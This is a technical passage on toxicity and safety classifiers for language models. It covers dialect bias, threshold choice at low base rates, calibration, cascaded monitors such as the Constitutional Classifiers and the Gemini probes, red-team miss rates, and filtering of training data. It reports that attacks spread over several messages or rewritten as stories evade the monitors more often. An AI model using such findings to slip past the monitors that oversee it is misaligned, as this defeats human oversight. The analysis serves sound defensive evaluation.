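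Annotator-specific models, such as the jury approach, let a developer choose whose judgments count. The jurors have to be chosen by the trait that explains the disagreement. Selecting them by race might barely change the verdicts on AAE, because Black and white annotators rated the AAE posts about equally offensive. Selecting jurors who speak the dialect makes more sense, but few datasets record whether annotators speak it.

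Using separate thresholds leaves the labels and the detector unchanged. In the example with eight comments, a threshold of 0.8 for comments that mention the group and 0.3 for all others would classify every comment correctly. This works because the subgroup AUC was 1, and it would do little for a group whose harmless and toxic comments have similar scores. The developer also needs a reliable way to tell which threshold applies. That is easy for German, harder for comments about a group, and most questionable for AAE, where the system would have to guess each author's dialect and treat people differently based on that guess.

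### From the detector to the language model

Developers also use toxicity detectors to make language models less toxic, and the detectors' biases can carry over to those models. Perplexity is a common measure of the damage. It is the exponential of the average −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gives each token. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. If detoxification lowers those probabilities to 1/40, the perplexity doubles to 40, which means the model is worse at predicting the text.

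Fine-tuning a model on non-toxic text, or using a toxicity detector to guide its choice of words, raises perplexity more on African American English and on text that mentions minorities than on white-aligned English. Stronger detoxification widens the gap. This evidence dates from 2021, so the size of the effect may be quite different in current models, but the cause remains. If a detector gives "gay" a high score, training against that detector makes the model less likely to use the word in a harmless biography as well as in an insult.

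Filtering a model's training data with a biased detector has a similar effect, as Hartmann and colleagues note in their history of Perspective. They add that the usual evaluation will miss the damage if developers also use that detector to score the finished model. A detector biased against the word "gay" will give a better toxicity score to a model that avoids mentioning gay people. Developers should therefore compare perplexity on African American English and on harmless text about minorities before and after detoxification, and have people who know the dialect read some of the model's replies to prompts written in it.

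## Setting the threshold when the behaviour is rare

Suppose a chatbot writes a million replies and 0.1 per cent of them are toxic. Its developer compares two thresholds for the same detector. At the loose threshold, the detector flags 90 per cent of the toxic replies and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. At the strict threshold, it flags 70 per cent of the toxic replies and 0.05 per cent of the harmless ones.

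| Threshold | Toxic replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Strict | 700 | about 500 | 58% |

Even with a false positive rate of only 1 per cent, the loose threshold would flag eleven harmless replies for every toxic one.

### How the base rate limits precision

Let π be the base rate, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate. Out of N replies, πN are toxic and the detector flags πNT of them. The remaining (1 − π)N are harmless and it flags (1 − π)NF of those. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels:

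precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

The ratio of correct to false flags is easier to work out by hand:

correct flags / false flags = π/(1 − π) × T/F

At a base rate of 0.1 per cent, π/(1 − π) is 1/999, so most flags are correct only if the true positive rate T is more than 999 times the false positive rate F. Since T can't exceed 1, F has to be below about 0.1 per cent. T/F is 90 at the loose threshold and 1,400 at the strict one, so only the strict threshold meets the condition. If F is clearly higher than the base rate, most flags will be wrong even if the detector catches every toxic reply.

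Developers often don't know the base rate. If only 0.01 per cent of the replies were toxic, precision at the strict threshold would fall from 58 to 12 per cent. A developer can try to estimate the base rate from the share of replies that the detector flags, r:

π = (r − F) / (T − F)

At the loose threshold, r is 1.089 per cent, which gives the correct estimate of 0.1 per cent. But if the developer had measured F as 1.05 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the estimate would be 0.044 per cent, less than half the true value.

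### Why accuracy and AUC hide the false alarms

Accuracy is 98.99 per cent at the loose threshold and 99.92 per cent at the strict one, compared with 99.90 per cent for a detector that never flags anything.

AUC is the area under the curve that plots T against F, so it averages the true positive rate over every false positive rate from 0 to 100 per cent. It can't distinguish the two thresholds, since they belong to the same detector, and it can be high even for a detector that has no good threshold. False positive rates below 0.1 per cent contribute at most 0.001 to the total. A detector that catches nothing until F reaches 1 per cent and everything from there on has an AUC of 0.99, but its precision on the million replies is never above 9 per cent.

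Hu and colleagues, who built the MULI detector, argue for reporting the true positive rate at a fixed low false positive rate. On ToxicChat, MULI had an accuracy of 97.7 per cent and Llama Guard 95.5 per cent, while a detector that never flagged anything would have scored 92.9 per cent. Although the two detectors' accuracies were close, MULI caught eight times as many toxic requests as Llama Guard at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The next table applies MULI's rates on ToxicChat to a million requests, 1,000 of them toxic.

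| False positive rate | True positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.3% | 983 | 99,900 | 1% |
| 1% | 81.2% | 812 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 42.5% | 425 | 999 | 30% |
| 0.01% | 24.0% | 240 | 100 | 71% |

The last row is the least reliable. ToxicChat's test set has 4,721 harmless requests, and 0.01 per cent of that is less than half a request, so the threshold for this row is one that produced no false flags in the test.

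A language model that answers only "toxic" or "not toxic" has no threshold to raise. GPT-4o flagged 71.8 per cent of ToxicChat's toxic requests and 1.4 per cent of the harmless ones. At those rates it would produce about 14,000 false flags on a million requests. To reduce these, the developer could rewrite the prompt or, if the service provides the logits of the two answers, turn them into a score.

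Some papers report the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the true positive rate. This measure focuses on the flagged examples, but it depends on the base rate in the test set. Llama Guard scored 0.70 on ToxicChat, where 7 per cent of requests are toxic, and 0.93 on LMSYS-Chat-1M, where 26 per cent are. Part of that difference comes from the base rates alone, and neither figure applies to traffic in which one reply in a thousand is toxic.

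### How many harmless examples a test needs

With n harmless test examples, the standard error of the measured false positive rate is

√(F(1 − F)/n)

When the false positive rate F is small, the relative error in measuring it depends almost entirely on the number of false flags in the test. With k false flags, the error is about 1/√k, so measuring F to within 10 per cent of its value takes about 100 false flags. If F is 0.1 per cent, the test needs about 100,000 harmless examples to produce that many.

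| Harmless examples | False flags | Approximate 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.03% to 0.23% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

Showing that the rate of false flags is below 0.1 per cent takes fewer examples if the detector wrongly flags none of them. With no false flags in n examples, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 3/n, so 3,000 examples are enough.

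The Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues had 33,132 short harmless prompts in its main test set but only 812 long ones. Its plain attention probe flagged none of the long ones, but that result is compatible with a false positive rate of 0.37 per cent, or 3,700 false flags per million long harmless prompts.

Wrong labels also matter more at such low rates. If one in a thousand test examples labelled harmless is toxic, a perfect detector will appear to have a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. A developer should read every apparent false positive, which doesn't take long when there are only a few dozen. Near-copies of the same example should count as one, because the detector will probably get all of them right or all of them wrong.

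### What a score of 0.7 means

A detector is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies. For example, about 70 per cent of the replies that score 0.7 should be toxic. A detector can rank replies well without being calibrated. If it is calibrated on one mix of examples, it will be miscalibrated on another.

Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, as Hartmann and colleagues report. Suppose a score s is perfectly calibrated on such a balanced set. If the toxic and harmless texts in real traffic are like those in the set, and only the mix differs, then the true probability p satisfies

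p/(1 − p) = s/(1 − s) × π/(1 − π)

For a score of 0.7 and a base rate of 0.1 per cent, the right-hand side is 2.33/999, so the probability is about 0.2 per cent. A reply would need a score of 0.999 to have an even chance of being toxic. In a logistic regression trained on balanced data, the same correction subtracts ln 999, or about 6.9, from the constant b.

Real traffic usually differs from the labelled data in more than the proportion of toxic text, so it is safer to measure how scores relate to the probability of toxicity. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, did this for tweets sent to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. They scored 8.93 million tweets with Perspective and sampled 1,000 of them, 50 from each score interval of 0.05. Five trained annotators labelled each sampled tweet without seeing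 its score. A tweet with a score of about 0.7 had only about a 20 per cent chance of being labelled toxic by a majority of annotators.

The researchers recalibrated the scores by fitting a curve that converts each score into a probability. They used isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting step function that never decreases as the score rises. They preferred a smooth curve fitted with Bayesian statistics, which also shows how uncertain the conversion is, but the two methods gave similar results.

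Fitting a curve to 80 per cent of the tweets reduced the Brier score on the remaining 20 per cent from 0.25 to 0.06. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is the label, 0 or 1. But individual annotators called only 12 to 103 of the 1,000 tweets toxic, so a forecast that ignored the text and always gave the overall toxic share would probably have had a Brier score below 0.1. Most of the improvement came from lowering toxicity scores that were far too high.

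Recalibration doesn't make a detector better at telling toxic replies from harmless ones. If the recalibration curve always rises, the replies stay in the same order, so the AUC and the available combinations of T and F don't change. A threshold of 0.7 on the old scores flags the same tweets as a threshold of 0.2 on the new ones.

Recalibration makes the scores usable for counting. If 50 tweets each have a 0.2 probability of being toxic, about 10 of them should be toxic. A count based on uncalibrated scores depends heavily on an arbitrary threshold. For example, Ivan Lewis, one candidate in the study, received ten tweets with a score above 0.7 but only two above 0.8.

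The probabilities depend on the annotators as well as the traffic. The five annotators agreed only moderately, and the curve was most uncertain for scores between 0.5 and 0.8, where the annotators disagreed most. That range includes the usual thresholds for Perspective, so Vidgen and colleagues suggest collecting extra labels there.

The meaning of a calibrated score still depends on the labels. A GitHub post quotes a description, apparently of Perspective, in which a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. The curve for the election tweets instead gives the probability that a majority would find the tweet toxic.

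### Choosing a threshold on the developer's own traffic

A detector's flag rate at a fixed threshold can change between datasets, as it did for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for weapons requests. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of three successive systems to give a flag rate of 0.1 per cent on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For the two-stage system, this was the rate of the second stage on its own. The three systems refused 0.073, 0.038 and 0.036 per cent of Anthropic's production traffic. The rates happened to fall, which is better for users, but they fell further for some systems than for others. Two detectors with equal false alarm rates on a public dataset may therefore have quite different rates in use.

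The shift can easily go in the opposite direction if users often write harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Tsatsos's probes flagged such prompts far more often than ordinary instructions.

Developers can choose a threshold on their own traffic with a few hundred labels:

1. Score 100,000 recent replies.
2. Have annotators label the 500 with the highest scores.
3. For each possible threshold in that range, calculate the share of flagged replies that are toxic.
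4. Choose a threshold and check its precision on a fresh sample.

At the base rate in the example, the strict threshold would flag about 120 of the 100,000 replies, so the labels would cover every flagged reply. The fresh sample matters because a threshold that looks best on one sample usually does so partly by chance.

This procedure measures precision but not the true positive rate, because the missed replies have low scores and nobody labels them. The strict threshold would miss 30 toxic replies among the 100,000, and labelling a random 2,000 of the unflagged replies would find only 0.6 of them on average. Sampling evenly across the scores, as Vidgen and colleagues did, finds more. Otherwise the developer has to measure the true positive rate on toxic replies collected another way, and those may be easier to detect than the ones in real traffic.

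### Putting costs into the choice

With calibrated probabilities, the best threshold follows from the costs of the two kinds of error. Leaving a reply alone when it has probability p of being toxic costs p × C_miss on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_false. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If blocking a good answer is as bad as letting an insult through, the threshold is 0.5. If letting the insult through is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09.

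Kramár and colleagues instead choose the threshold from error rates on validation data, which works for uncalibrated scores too. They minimise

Σ w_i e_i / Σ w_i

where e_i is the error rate on dataset i. The weight w_i is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. They want almost never to flag an ordinary prompt, while an occasional false alarm on a harmless security question is acceptable to them.

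These weights apply to error rates, not individual mistakes. In the million replies, one percentage point of the false positive rate is 9,990 replies, while one percentage point of the miss rate is 10. Weights of 50 on the false positive rate and 5 on the miss rate therefore make one miss count as much as about 100 false alarms. When the behaviour is this rare, these weights put catching it ahead of users' convenience, even though the false positive rate has the larger weight.

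The table shows how much this matters by comparing the weighted error at the loose and strict thresholds, leaving out hard negatives.

| Threshold | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | (50 × 1% + 5 × 10%) / 55 = 1.8% | (50 × 1% + 1 × 10%) / 51 = 1.2% |
| Strict | (50 × 0.05% + 5 × 30%) / 55 = 2.8% | (50 × 0.05% + 1 × 30%) / 51 = 0.6% |

With misses weighted 5, the loose threshold scores better than the strict one, even though 92 per cent of its flags are wrong. But it catches only 200 more toxic replies and raises about 9,500 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if one miss is at least as bad as 47 false alarms.

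Kramár and colleagues originally weighted misses 1. They changed the weight to 5 after seeing how many attacks their detectors missed, and they published both sets of results. These are the figures for their selected probe:

| Test set | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 1.23% | 0.37% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 6.71% | 2.01% |
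| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Attacks over several messages missed | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.46% | 69.61% |

The weights also changed which detector did best. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify requests, had the lowest weighted error of all when misses had a weight of 5, but six of the probes did better when misses had a weight of 1. The ranking changed because the probes could move to a stricter threshold, whereas Flash gives a verdict without one. A claim that a probe matches or beats a language model may therefore hold only for one set of weights, so developers should choose their weights before they see the results.

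#### When other weights are right

How heavily to weigh misses against false alarms for toxicity depends on what happens to flagged replies. If moderators read them all, the time they have may determine the threshold. They would read 1,200 replies per million at the strict threshold and 10,890 at the loose one. If the system blocks flagged replies, each false alarm denies a user a good answer, and few developers would accept 47 false alarms to prevent one insult. For instructions on making a weapon, where a single miss could lead to deaths, accepting hundreds of false alarms may be reasonable.

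The chance of a false alarm also grows over a conversation. If errors are independent, a user who receives 20 harmless replies has a 1 per cent chance of at least one false alarm at the strict threshold and an 18 per cent chance at the loose one.

A low weight for hard negatives makes sense when few users write them and those users have another way to get help. It would be a poor choice for a service used mainly by security professionals. It is also risky for a toxicity detector, where the hard negatives include people quoting abuse they have received or describing their own identity. False alarms would mostly affect the groups the detector should protect, so a developer should give these examples a higher weight or set a separate limit on the false positive rate for each group.

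Developers can also set a fixed limit, such as a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and choose the threshold that catches the most toxic replies without exceeding it. This is easier to explain than a set of weights. Kramár and colleagues tried fixed limits but found the results confusing, because a tiny change in a detector's error rate could push it over the limit.

### Cascades

In a cascade, a false alarm in the first stage only leads to a second check, so the first threshold can be very loose. Suppose the first stage flags 95 per cent of the toxic replies and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. A larger model then checks the flagged replies and keeps the flag on 90 per cent of the toxic ones and 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

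| | Toxic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All replies | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Sent to the larger model | 950 | 49,950 | 50,900 |
| Flagged at the end | 855 | about 500 | about 1,350 |

The cascade raises as many false flags as the strict threshold but catches 855 toxic replies instead of 700, and its precision is 63 per cent. The larger model reads only 5 per cent of the traffic. It can't recover the 50 toxic replies that the first stage let through, however accurate it is.

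The 1 per cent false-positive rate assumed for the larger model may be too low, because the first stage has already wrongly flagged every harmless reply that reaches it, and these replies are probably harder than average to classify. If the larger model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of them, there would be 4,995 false flags and precision would fall to 15 per cent. Developers should therefore measure the second stage's error rates on replies that the first stage has escalated. It also helps if the two stages make different mistakes, as the probe and the separate classifier did in Cunningham and colleagues' tests.

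The paper's results also illustrate how much compute a cascade saves. In an earlier Anthropic system, the first stage was a language model about a third the size of the second, and it passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. If the larger model uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the first stage uses 0.33 units and the second averages 0.1, so screening accounts for 77 per cent of the total. The later system screens with a probe, which uses almost no compute, and passes on 5.5 per cent of traffic. It therefore uses about 0.055 units per exchange instead of 0.43, in line with the eightfold saving that the paper reports.

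The later system doesn't discard the probe's score after escalating an exchange. It combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

A very confident probe can therefore outweigh a mildly doubtful classifier.

Kramár and colleagues use a cascade with two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts below the lower threshold pass, prompts above the upper one count as attacks, and only those in between go to the larger model. To set the thresholds, they first send every validation prompt to the larger model. They then return prompts to the probe from either end of its score range, each time choosing the end that adds the least weighted error per call saved. Returning a prompt sometimes lowers the error, because the probe is right about some prompts that the larger model gets wrong.

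### Escalation and refusal rates in practice

Anthropic tested its later system in a shadow deployment, scoring live traffic without acting on it. Between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic to a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. Per million exchanges, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags for refusal.

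The 0.05 per cent refusal rate is about a third lower than the 0.073 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the original Constitutional Classifiers. This is a fairer comparison than the one they make with the 0.38 per cent that Anthropic researchers reported for the original in 2025, which probably exaggerates the improvement. Two of the intermediate systems refused even less, at 0.038 and 0.036 per cent, though both cost far more to run.

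The Gemini figures come from test sets, not live traffic. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade of their probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The cascade called Flash on less than 10 per cent of cases, a share they give as 8 per cent in one place and about 3 per cent in another. The saving is large either way, but the reduction in error is uncertain because most of the confidence intervals overlap.

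A refusal rate is not a false positive rate, because it includes correct refusals:

refusal rate = πT + (1 − π)F

If none of Anthropic's traffic was harmful, the refusal rate of 0.05 per cent was also the false positive rate. If 0.03 per cent of the traffic was harmful and the system caught all of it, the false positive rate was only 0.02 per cent. The refusal rate is therefore an upper limit on the false positive rate when harmful traffic is rare, but it does not determine precision. To measure precision, someone has to read a sample of the refusals.

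A refusal rate can also fall because a system misses more attacks, so it needs to be read alongside a measure of misses. Anthropic paid people to attack each system with eight questions about weapons, and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of them. The testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the later system and 13 in 695,000 on the earlier design. If both systems were equally easy to break, we would expect about four in 198,000 attempts, with roughly a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The result is encouraging, but the testers found too few vulnerabilities to show that the later system misses fewer attacks.

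## Filtering training data and replies

A detector can remove text from the training data, from a set of draft replies, or from a reply the model is still writing. If it deletes a harmless document from the training data, the model never learns from that document and users can't tell. If it discards a harmless draft, the model has to generate another. If it stops a harmless reply halfway, the user sees a good answer cut off.

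### Removing toxic documents before training

Developers first train a language model on a very large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. To filter the collection, they score each document and delete those above a threshold. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective in this way. More recently, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters for "not safe for work" content and personal data, and plans for detectors for individual harms.

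Filtering after pretraining works less well. Gehman and colleagues trained existing models further on non-toxic text. The models then wrote less toxic text without a prompt, but prompts could still lead them to write toxic continuations.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of English web pages, and trained three more on filtered versions from the start. The last two columns give the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

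| Deleted documents scoring above | Documents kept | After a non-toxic prompt | After a toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| no filter | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

The strictest filter hurt the model's general ability to predict text nearly as much as shrinking it to a third of its size. The model's loss (the average −log p per token) rose by 7 per cent on the least toxic documents and 34 per cent on the most toxic ones. The filtered model was also worse at recognising toxicity. A classifier on its activations had an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for the unfiltered model.

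Human raters confirmed that filtering made the models less toxic. But after the strongest interventions, they judged most continuations that still had high Perspective scores to be harmless. Among the strictest model's continuations with scores above 0.5, 30 per cent contained the word "gay", so lowering the scores further would partly have meant teaching the model to avoid that word.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured the loss in performance on other tasks. They pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on differently filtered data, then fine-tuned each one on the task being tested. The table shows the results for question answering.

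| Deleted documents | Documents kept | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7% |

The models trained on the most heavily filtered data generated the least toxic text and were the worst at identifying it. The inverse filter in the last row, which deletes the least toxic documents, gave the best toxicity identification on every test dataset.

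Longpre and colleagues note that the losses in question answering may come from having less data. That can't be the whole explanation, because a filter for low-quality text deleted 27 per cent of the documents and still raised the average score by 1.2 per cent. Because pretraining is expensive, they could repeat few experiments, so differences of a fraction of a point mean very little.

The two studies also show why a developer shouldn't copy a threshold from someone else's work. Welbl and colleagues kept 85 per cent of C4 at a threshold of 0.2, while Longpre and colleagues kept only 61 per cent at the more lenient 0.3, probably partly because their version of C4 still contained pages with swearwords.

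### Keeping some toxic text on purpose

If filtering makes a model worse at recognising toxicity, it may also make toxicity harder to remove later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this idea. A model has to represent many more concepts than its activation vectors have coordinates, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They measure the overlap for concept i as

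E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

where v_i is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1. If the toxicity direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech, moving an activation one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the other direction. In a toy model, the overlap for a rare concept fell as the researchers added more training data about it.

They then trained Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of C4 plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. Probes for toxicity were slightly but significantly more accurate on the model with 25 per cent 4chan text than on the model with none.

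The next table compares the clean model with one whose training data was 10 per cent 4chan text. Steering here means shifting the activations away from toxicity as the model writes. Perspective scores toxicity from 0 to 100.

| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
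| Clean | weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Without steering, the model that had seen 4chan was more toxic. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model on both ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, at almost the same loss. The advantage was less clear with heavier steering. At a loss of about 2.85, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

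Including 4chan text in the training data also made methods other than steering more effective. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, reduced toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts to 13.0 for the model trained with 4chan text and 29.7 for the one trained without it. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers gave a much smaller difference (25.8 against 28.0). With steering, the benefit shrank once 4chan text made up more than 10 per cent of the data.

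Li and colleagues call this a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic data, which is too strong a claim for a study of one small model and one source of toxic text. 4chan data also adds slang and argument, so a comparison with the same amount of polite forum text would help to isolate the effect of toxicity. Anyone who releases the model without further training releases the more toxic version. The study does show that a developer should judge a filter by the model after all later training, not by the pretrained model alone.

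### Why filtering works better for dangerous knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, got a much better result from filtering when the target was knowledge related to biological weapons. Their filter has two stages. The first keeps any document that contains fewer than two terms from a list of technical terms written by a language model. A classifier trained on 198,184 documents then judges the rest. The whole filter used less than 1 per cent of the training compute.

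For the main corpus of their two principal filtered models, they skipped the classifier and deleted every document with at least two listed terms, which removed 8.4 per cent of the total. In the final stage of training, using the classifier reduced the share deleted from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so filtering didn't reduce the amount of training.

The filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, did no better than chance on questions about biological threats when they weren't given a list of answers to compare. Their general abilities showed no clear decline. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on relevant text for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as models protected only after pretraining. But they could still use a passage in the prompt that contained the answer, so filtering wouldn't stop a model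 that can search the web from using what it finds there.

These results are compatible with the ones on toxicity. An insult needs only common words and a hostile way of combining them, and both occur in novels, news reports and arguments that a sensible filter would keep. A laboratory technique, by contrast, depends on particular facts that appear in a small share of documents. If the developer deletes those documents, the model can't infer the facts from the rest. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that the difference is between propensities and knowledge.

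Rathi and Radford (2026) give a related explanation for refusals in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They filtered medical text, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, by removing single tokens instead of whole documents. After training to refuse medical questions, their model refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. They suggest this was because the model only had to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. A model can't recognise toxicity that way, because the same words also appear in harmless text it was trained on.

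The method of filtering matters too. The model trained on data from which whole medical documents had been removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Token filtering was also far more thorough. An unfiltered model matched the largest token-filtered model at predicting medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the compute, compared with one thirtieth for document filtering.

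A milder version leaves the flagged tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. This might suit toxicity, since insults would still appear in context and a single insult wouldn't exclude a whole book from training. Rathi and Radford tested it only on medicine.

Developers can also shape a model's propensities by adding good examples to its training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding documents about AI systems behaving well improved a model's behaviour more than only removing discussion of AI systems behaving badly.

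### Finding the mistakes in a filtered corpus

When a filter wrongly removes a document from the training data, nobody is likely to complain, because the people most likely to suffer are those whose dialect or identity the detector wrongly flags, and they can't trace a clumsy reply to a web page the model was never trained on. In an interview with Tech Brew, Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman warned that it is "easy to overdo it" with this kind of filtering.

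A detector's mistakes can spread beyond the company that made them. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that anyone who filters a public dataset also influences the models that other developers train on it, without those developers knowing. The paper focuses mainly on deliberate censorship, but an unintentionally biased detector would spread its errors in the same way.

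A developer should therefore keep the deleted documents, or at least their identifiers and scores, and have people read a random sample. It also helps to compare the share of pages deleted across dialects and across the groups the pages discuss. Missing a toxic page matters less here than wrongly deleting pages across a whole topic, since one more toxic page among hundreds of millions changes very little. Misses can matter more when filtering out dangerous knowledge, because a few missed documents may contain the crucial facts.

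### Choosing among candidate replies

In rejection sampling, a model drafts replies one at a time until the detector accepts one. Suppose 10 per cent of drafts are toxic, and the detector flags 80 per cent of the toxic drafts and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 drafts:

| | Toxic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Discarded | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Accepted | 20 | 855 | 875 |

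The toxic share falls from 10 per cent to 20/875, or 2.3 per cent. The detector discards 12.5 per cent of the drafts, so the model writes 1.14 drafts on average for each one accepted. With T and F as before and π now the share of drafts that are toxic, the toxic share after filtering is

π(1 − T) / (π(1 − T) + (1 − π)(1 − F))

Welbl and colleagues' system generated up to four drafts and showed the first that scored below 0.01 on a toxicity classifier, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. For non-toxic prompts, this cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 44 to 5 per cent, a bigger improvement than the strictest corpus filter made. Combining the two cut it to 1 per cent. They sensibly used different classifiers for filtering and grading, but the filter's training labels came from Civil Comments, whose annotators followed Perspective's guidelines, so both classifiers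 may miss the same insults.

The average rate of toxic replies can be much lower than the rate on difficult prompts. Suppose a user provokes the model into producing toxic drafts 95 per cent of the time, and the detector misses 20 per cent of them. If the system drafts once and refuses whenever the detector flags the draft, the user sees a toxic reply 19 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.2). If it drafts up to four times before refusing, and the detector's errors are independent, that rises to 53 per cent, because each retry gives the detector another chance to miss a toxic draft. Developers should limit retries and have the system refuse after several flags in a row.

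#### Why more candidates can make things worse

In best-of-n selection, the model writes n drafts and the system shows the one with the best score. If the score measures only toxicity, the system picks the draft that the detector rates least toxic, which may be harmless or may be an insult that the detector scores far too low.

Suppose one draft in 100 is a politely worded insult that scores lower than any harmless draft. The system will show it whenever it appears among the n drafts, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

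| Drafts | Chance of showing the insult |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 100 | 63% |

More drafts help with crude insults, because a better-scoring draft is nearly always available. The detector's average score on the replies shown would therefore keep improving while users saw polite insults more and more often.

The draft with the lowest toxicity score may also be evasive and unhelpful. It is safer to discard the drafts that score above a threshold and show the most helpful of the rest. If helpfulness is unrelated to toxicity, the toxic share in the first example stays at 2.3 per cent however many drafts the model writes. People should then read a sample of the replies the system selects from the same number of drafts as in real use.

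Users can't see the discarded drafts, so only the developer can notice a false alarm. False alarms waste computation and also change which reply a user gets. If the detector scores text as more toxic when it contains the word "gay", someone who asks for advice about coming out will get whichever draft uses the word least.

Perplexity is a poor check for this kind of damage. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every possible text with probability at least ε, it can't raise the loss per token by more than −(1/n) ln ε, where n is the text's length in tokens. Suppose the filter rejects 90 per cent of texts about women. For a text of 100 tokens, the loss rises by at most 0.023 per token, which a developer would hardly notice. Developers would see the problem if they counted how often the detector discards drafts about each group.

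### Acting while the model writes

A system that scores every token can act before a reply is finished. If a model writes 50 tokens a second and a typical reply has 400 tokens, the reply takes 8 seconds to write.

| Action | Added delay | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the flag | none | the user sees a good answer break off |
| Show text 16 tokens late, and stop at the flag | 0.3 seconds | the same, slightly earlier |
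| Withhold the reply until it passes | 8 seconds before the first word, plus the check | a notice replaces a good answer |
| Rewrite the flagged reply | about 8 seconds more, plus another check | a good answer changes, perhaps unnoticed |
| Send it to a person | minutes to days | a good answer arrives late |

The simplest choice is to stop generating when the detector flags the text, but by then the user has already read the insult. Showing the text after a short delay fixes this if the detector flags the insult within the delay. If a sarcastic reply is insulting only when read as a whole, the system has to withhold all of it until the detector has checked it.

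A cascade can limit the delay. In the earlier example, only about 5 per cent of replies went to the larger model. If its check takes one second, the average delay it adds is 0.05 seconds, although those 5 per cent of replies are delayed by the full second.

Rewriting keeps the useful part of an answer. If the detector flags "Because you are an idiot" at "idiot", the system can go back to "Because" and continue from there, which takes only a fraction of a second. It should limit the number of attempts, for the same reason as in rejection sampling. Rewriting a finished reply is riskier, because the new version may leave out a fact or quotation that the user needed. At the strict threshold used earlier, about two in five flags were false, so about two in five rewrites would alter an acceptable answer.

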